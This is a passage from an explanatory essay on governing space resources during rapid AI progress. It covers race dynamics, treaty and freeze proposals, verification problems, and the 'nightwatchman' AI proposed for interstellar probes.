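A race could also waste the resources it was meant to win. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor describe settlers who burn up energy to send more probes at speeds ever closer to that of light, each hoping to reach new stars first. Delaney and Taylor do not know how much this would destroy, because it depends on how quickly someone could use up a star's energy. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, an online discussion, one participant considers such waste possible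 but unlikely, since the competitors could negotiate to avoid it. Negotiating would require them to trust one another's promises about places they could not see.

### Arguments for seizing the resources quickly

The most direct argument against holding back is that the prize could become large and near. Davidson bet against factories doubling every month, but he later added a note that the more relevant starting point is the much more capable AI that would follow a burst of software progress, and that this makes very fast growth more plausible. With growth that fast, even today's lead of some months could be decisive.

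A leader might also trust its rival's intentions less than its own. A democratic government could argue that leaving half the solar system to a dictatorship would be worse than taking it all. MacAskill wants to prevent autocracies from dominating the world, but he does not think a democracy would be a safe alternative. He argues that a government may stop being democratic once it no longer needs its citizens as workers or soldiers. The case for seizing resources on behalf of democracy would therefore depend on institutions that AI might weaken.

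The hardest problem is that a promise may not bind a state that has outgrown everyone else. MacAskill suggests that cooperation would be easier than it looks, because the United States and China would be in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does best by cheating, no matter what the other does. When the game repeats, each can punish the other for cheating in an earlier round, so both may do better by cooperating. For example, the United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep to that limit, and China could then do the same. MacAskill expects spying to reveal most breaches.

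This works only while each side can punish the other. A country that had taken most of the Sun's energy would no longer need to fear retaliation, so it would have a reason to cheat to reach that position. Its rivals would expect this and might cheat earlier. MacAskill acknowledges that very rapid progress could tempt a country to break a commitment and overtake its competitor before the competitor found out. American and Soviet officials could treat their promises about the Moon as serious in 1967 because neither country could use the Moon to escape the other's retaliation.

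AI might substitute for retaliation. MacAskill thinks it could enforce commitments indefinitely, and Davidson also considers credible commitments possible. For instance, a leader might give control of its space factories to AI systems that would refuse an order to take more than the leader's share. Its rivals would have to inspect those systems and confirm that the leader had no others and could not retrain them. They would have to do this before they fell behind, because afterwards they could not insist on it.

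*On owning galaxies* is more sceptical. It criticises people who discuss how to divide up galaxies for assuming that property rights, and humanity itself, will survive superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On this view, a treaty between governments matters little if neither government controls the machines that go into space. But a leader that expects to own what its machines seize makes the same assumption, so the objection is as much a reason to slow the race as to doubt the treaty.

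### Proposals for sharing or delay

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list races for resources in space among the "grand challenges" of rapid AI progress, along with new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled dictatorships. They argue that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

MacAskill's later essay describes several ways to delay the race. Governments could ban owning or using certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone used them. They could also sign weaker agreements like the Artemis Accords, or develop shared norms. The leading countries, above all the United States, could set precedents by restricting themselves without a treaty. MacAskill notes that an agreement to leave space resources alone would also greatly reduce how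 far industry could grow.

Governments have little reason to accept strict limits while they think rapid expansion is decades away. MacAskill therefore suggests "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had started or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Officials would give up nothing unless one of these unlikely events happened, but they might then have little time to act. If the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1 per cent to equal size in under seven years. If it doubled every month, this would take under seven months.

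MacAskill would also have such commitments expire after perhaps twenty years, or after computers had done a certain amount of work, unless governments renewed them. His example is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought these into force four years later. He says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But industry that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold over the same nine years, so a temporary agreement on space would need firm limits on growth while the talks continued.

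MacAskill's most modest proposal is a clause in any new space law or treaty that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Governments might instead allow only journeys that others had verified to be scientific. He thinks the clause would meet little resistance, presumably because no government has plans it would disrupt. In 1960, Eisenhower made a similar argument about claims in space.

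MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention at which countries would draft limits on AI and treaties on newly available resources in space and on Earth. Only states that verifiably paused their AI development could send delegates. They would earn a say in the rules by pausing, much as countries earned a seat at the Antarctic conference through scientific work. The prospect of a seat would influence a country that expected to need the treaties, but a leader confident of winning without them might not attend.

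The United States might be able to pause AI development and still compete with China. Parrack argues in Forethought's research summaries that its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than its lead of a few months. As AI takes over research, this computing power would let the United States catch up or pull ahead faster. He thinks the main danger is two things going wrong together, such as the United States slowing down while its controls on chip exports fail.

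The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much longer delay. In its scenario, which is a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act together to hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That would also give them ten more years to settle the rules for space, but they would have to agree about AI first. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that serious delay may need more international agreement than is feasible, because a growing private space industry has strong incentives to continue. It also warns that early races to the Moon or Mars could create lasting uncooperative habits.

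Moorhouse gives a reason not to postpone everything. In "Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?", summarised in *Our research*, he argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows what will happen. If two states each have an even chance of winning the whole solar system, both may prefer a guaranteed half, for the same reason that people buy insurance. Once one state knows it has won, the same deal would require it to give up half the solar system and get nothing in return.

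This conflicts with the argument for careful moral reflection, because reflection takes time, during which it becomes clear who will win. Governments could partly avoid the conflict by agreeing early about who would get a share of space and deciding later what anyone may do with their share. They would still have to decide at once whether to divide space by country, by population or in some other way, which is itself a moral question.

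### What each arrangement would need

A reservation of rights is the easiest option to announce but the hardest to rely on. States that belong to the Outer Space Treaty have already given up territorial claims in space, so they cannot reserve a right to make one later. They could reserve their position on extracting resources, or their right to an eventual share, but this would protect little unless everyone also stopped expanding.

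Such a freeze would have to limit physical industry, for example by capping the mass or power of machines in space and banning those that copy themselves. Other countries can see rocket launches, but a self-replicating factory might need only a few launches, so inspectors would have to examine the machines beforehand and then watch what they built. The Space Review describes a proposal called Fortress Moon, a network of sensors and satellites between the Earth and the Moon that would show who was doing what. The network would also include weapons, so its owner could use it to break a freeze as well as to verify one. It would not cover asteroids on the far side of the Sun, which telescopes on Earth cannot observe.

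A freeze would have to begin before one country had a lead that the others could not overcome. If the leader froze its industry at ten times the size of its rival's, its industry would still be ten times as large when growth resumed. The rival might accept this if it got time to catch up in technology, but it would probably ask for a share as well.

A state that renounced space resources would promise never to take exclusive control of them. The promise would have to define what it forbids much more clearly than Article II does, because a country could keep a promise not to own an asteroid while its companies dismantled the asteroid. MacAskill points out that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies contain far more resources than the Moon. Checks would have to continue for as long as anyone could still seize the resources,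 and a year's notice of withdrawal would be far too short if industry grew quickly. Like the promise about the Moon, a renunciation would be easiest to obtain before any country was confident of winning.

Dividing space among countries would let them use it while limiting what each could take. Asteroids are fairly simple to allocate, but sunlight is harder because collectors close to the Sun can shade those farther out, so two countries with equal areas of collectors could receive very different amounts of energy. Inspectors would have to measure the energy each country received and control who could build nearest the Sun. A large swarm of collectors would be difficult to hide, since it would block sunlight and give off heat. The small early factories would be easier to miss, although stopping them would matter most.

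Distance makes enforcement much harder beyond the solar system. Delaney and Taylor cite Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. A radio signal crosses the solar system in hours but takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star. If settlers in one galaxy conquered another, people in neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years.

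Their solution is to put a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with a narrow set of rules, on every probe that leaves the solar system. It would keep enough power to overrule everyone in the new colony, and would stop them from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves.

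Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that their proposal could make a bad rule permanent, that one fault might affect every colony, and that the AI would have to watch large industrial sites closely. The rules would also be hard to write. In *AI 2040*, an online discussion of the scenario, a commenter quotes a passage from the scenario's supplement on space, according to which even advanced AI might need to think hard about exactly what to ban as torture or slavery. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose their proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules, and they would trust no present government with such power.

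The nightwatchman would have to be ready before anyone launched a probe that could win a race to other stars, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up. Delaney and Taylor do not know how capable a probe would have to be to start such a race, so governments would have to limit probes' capabilities without knowing exactly what level was dangerous.
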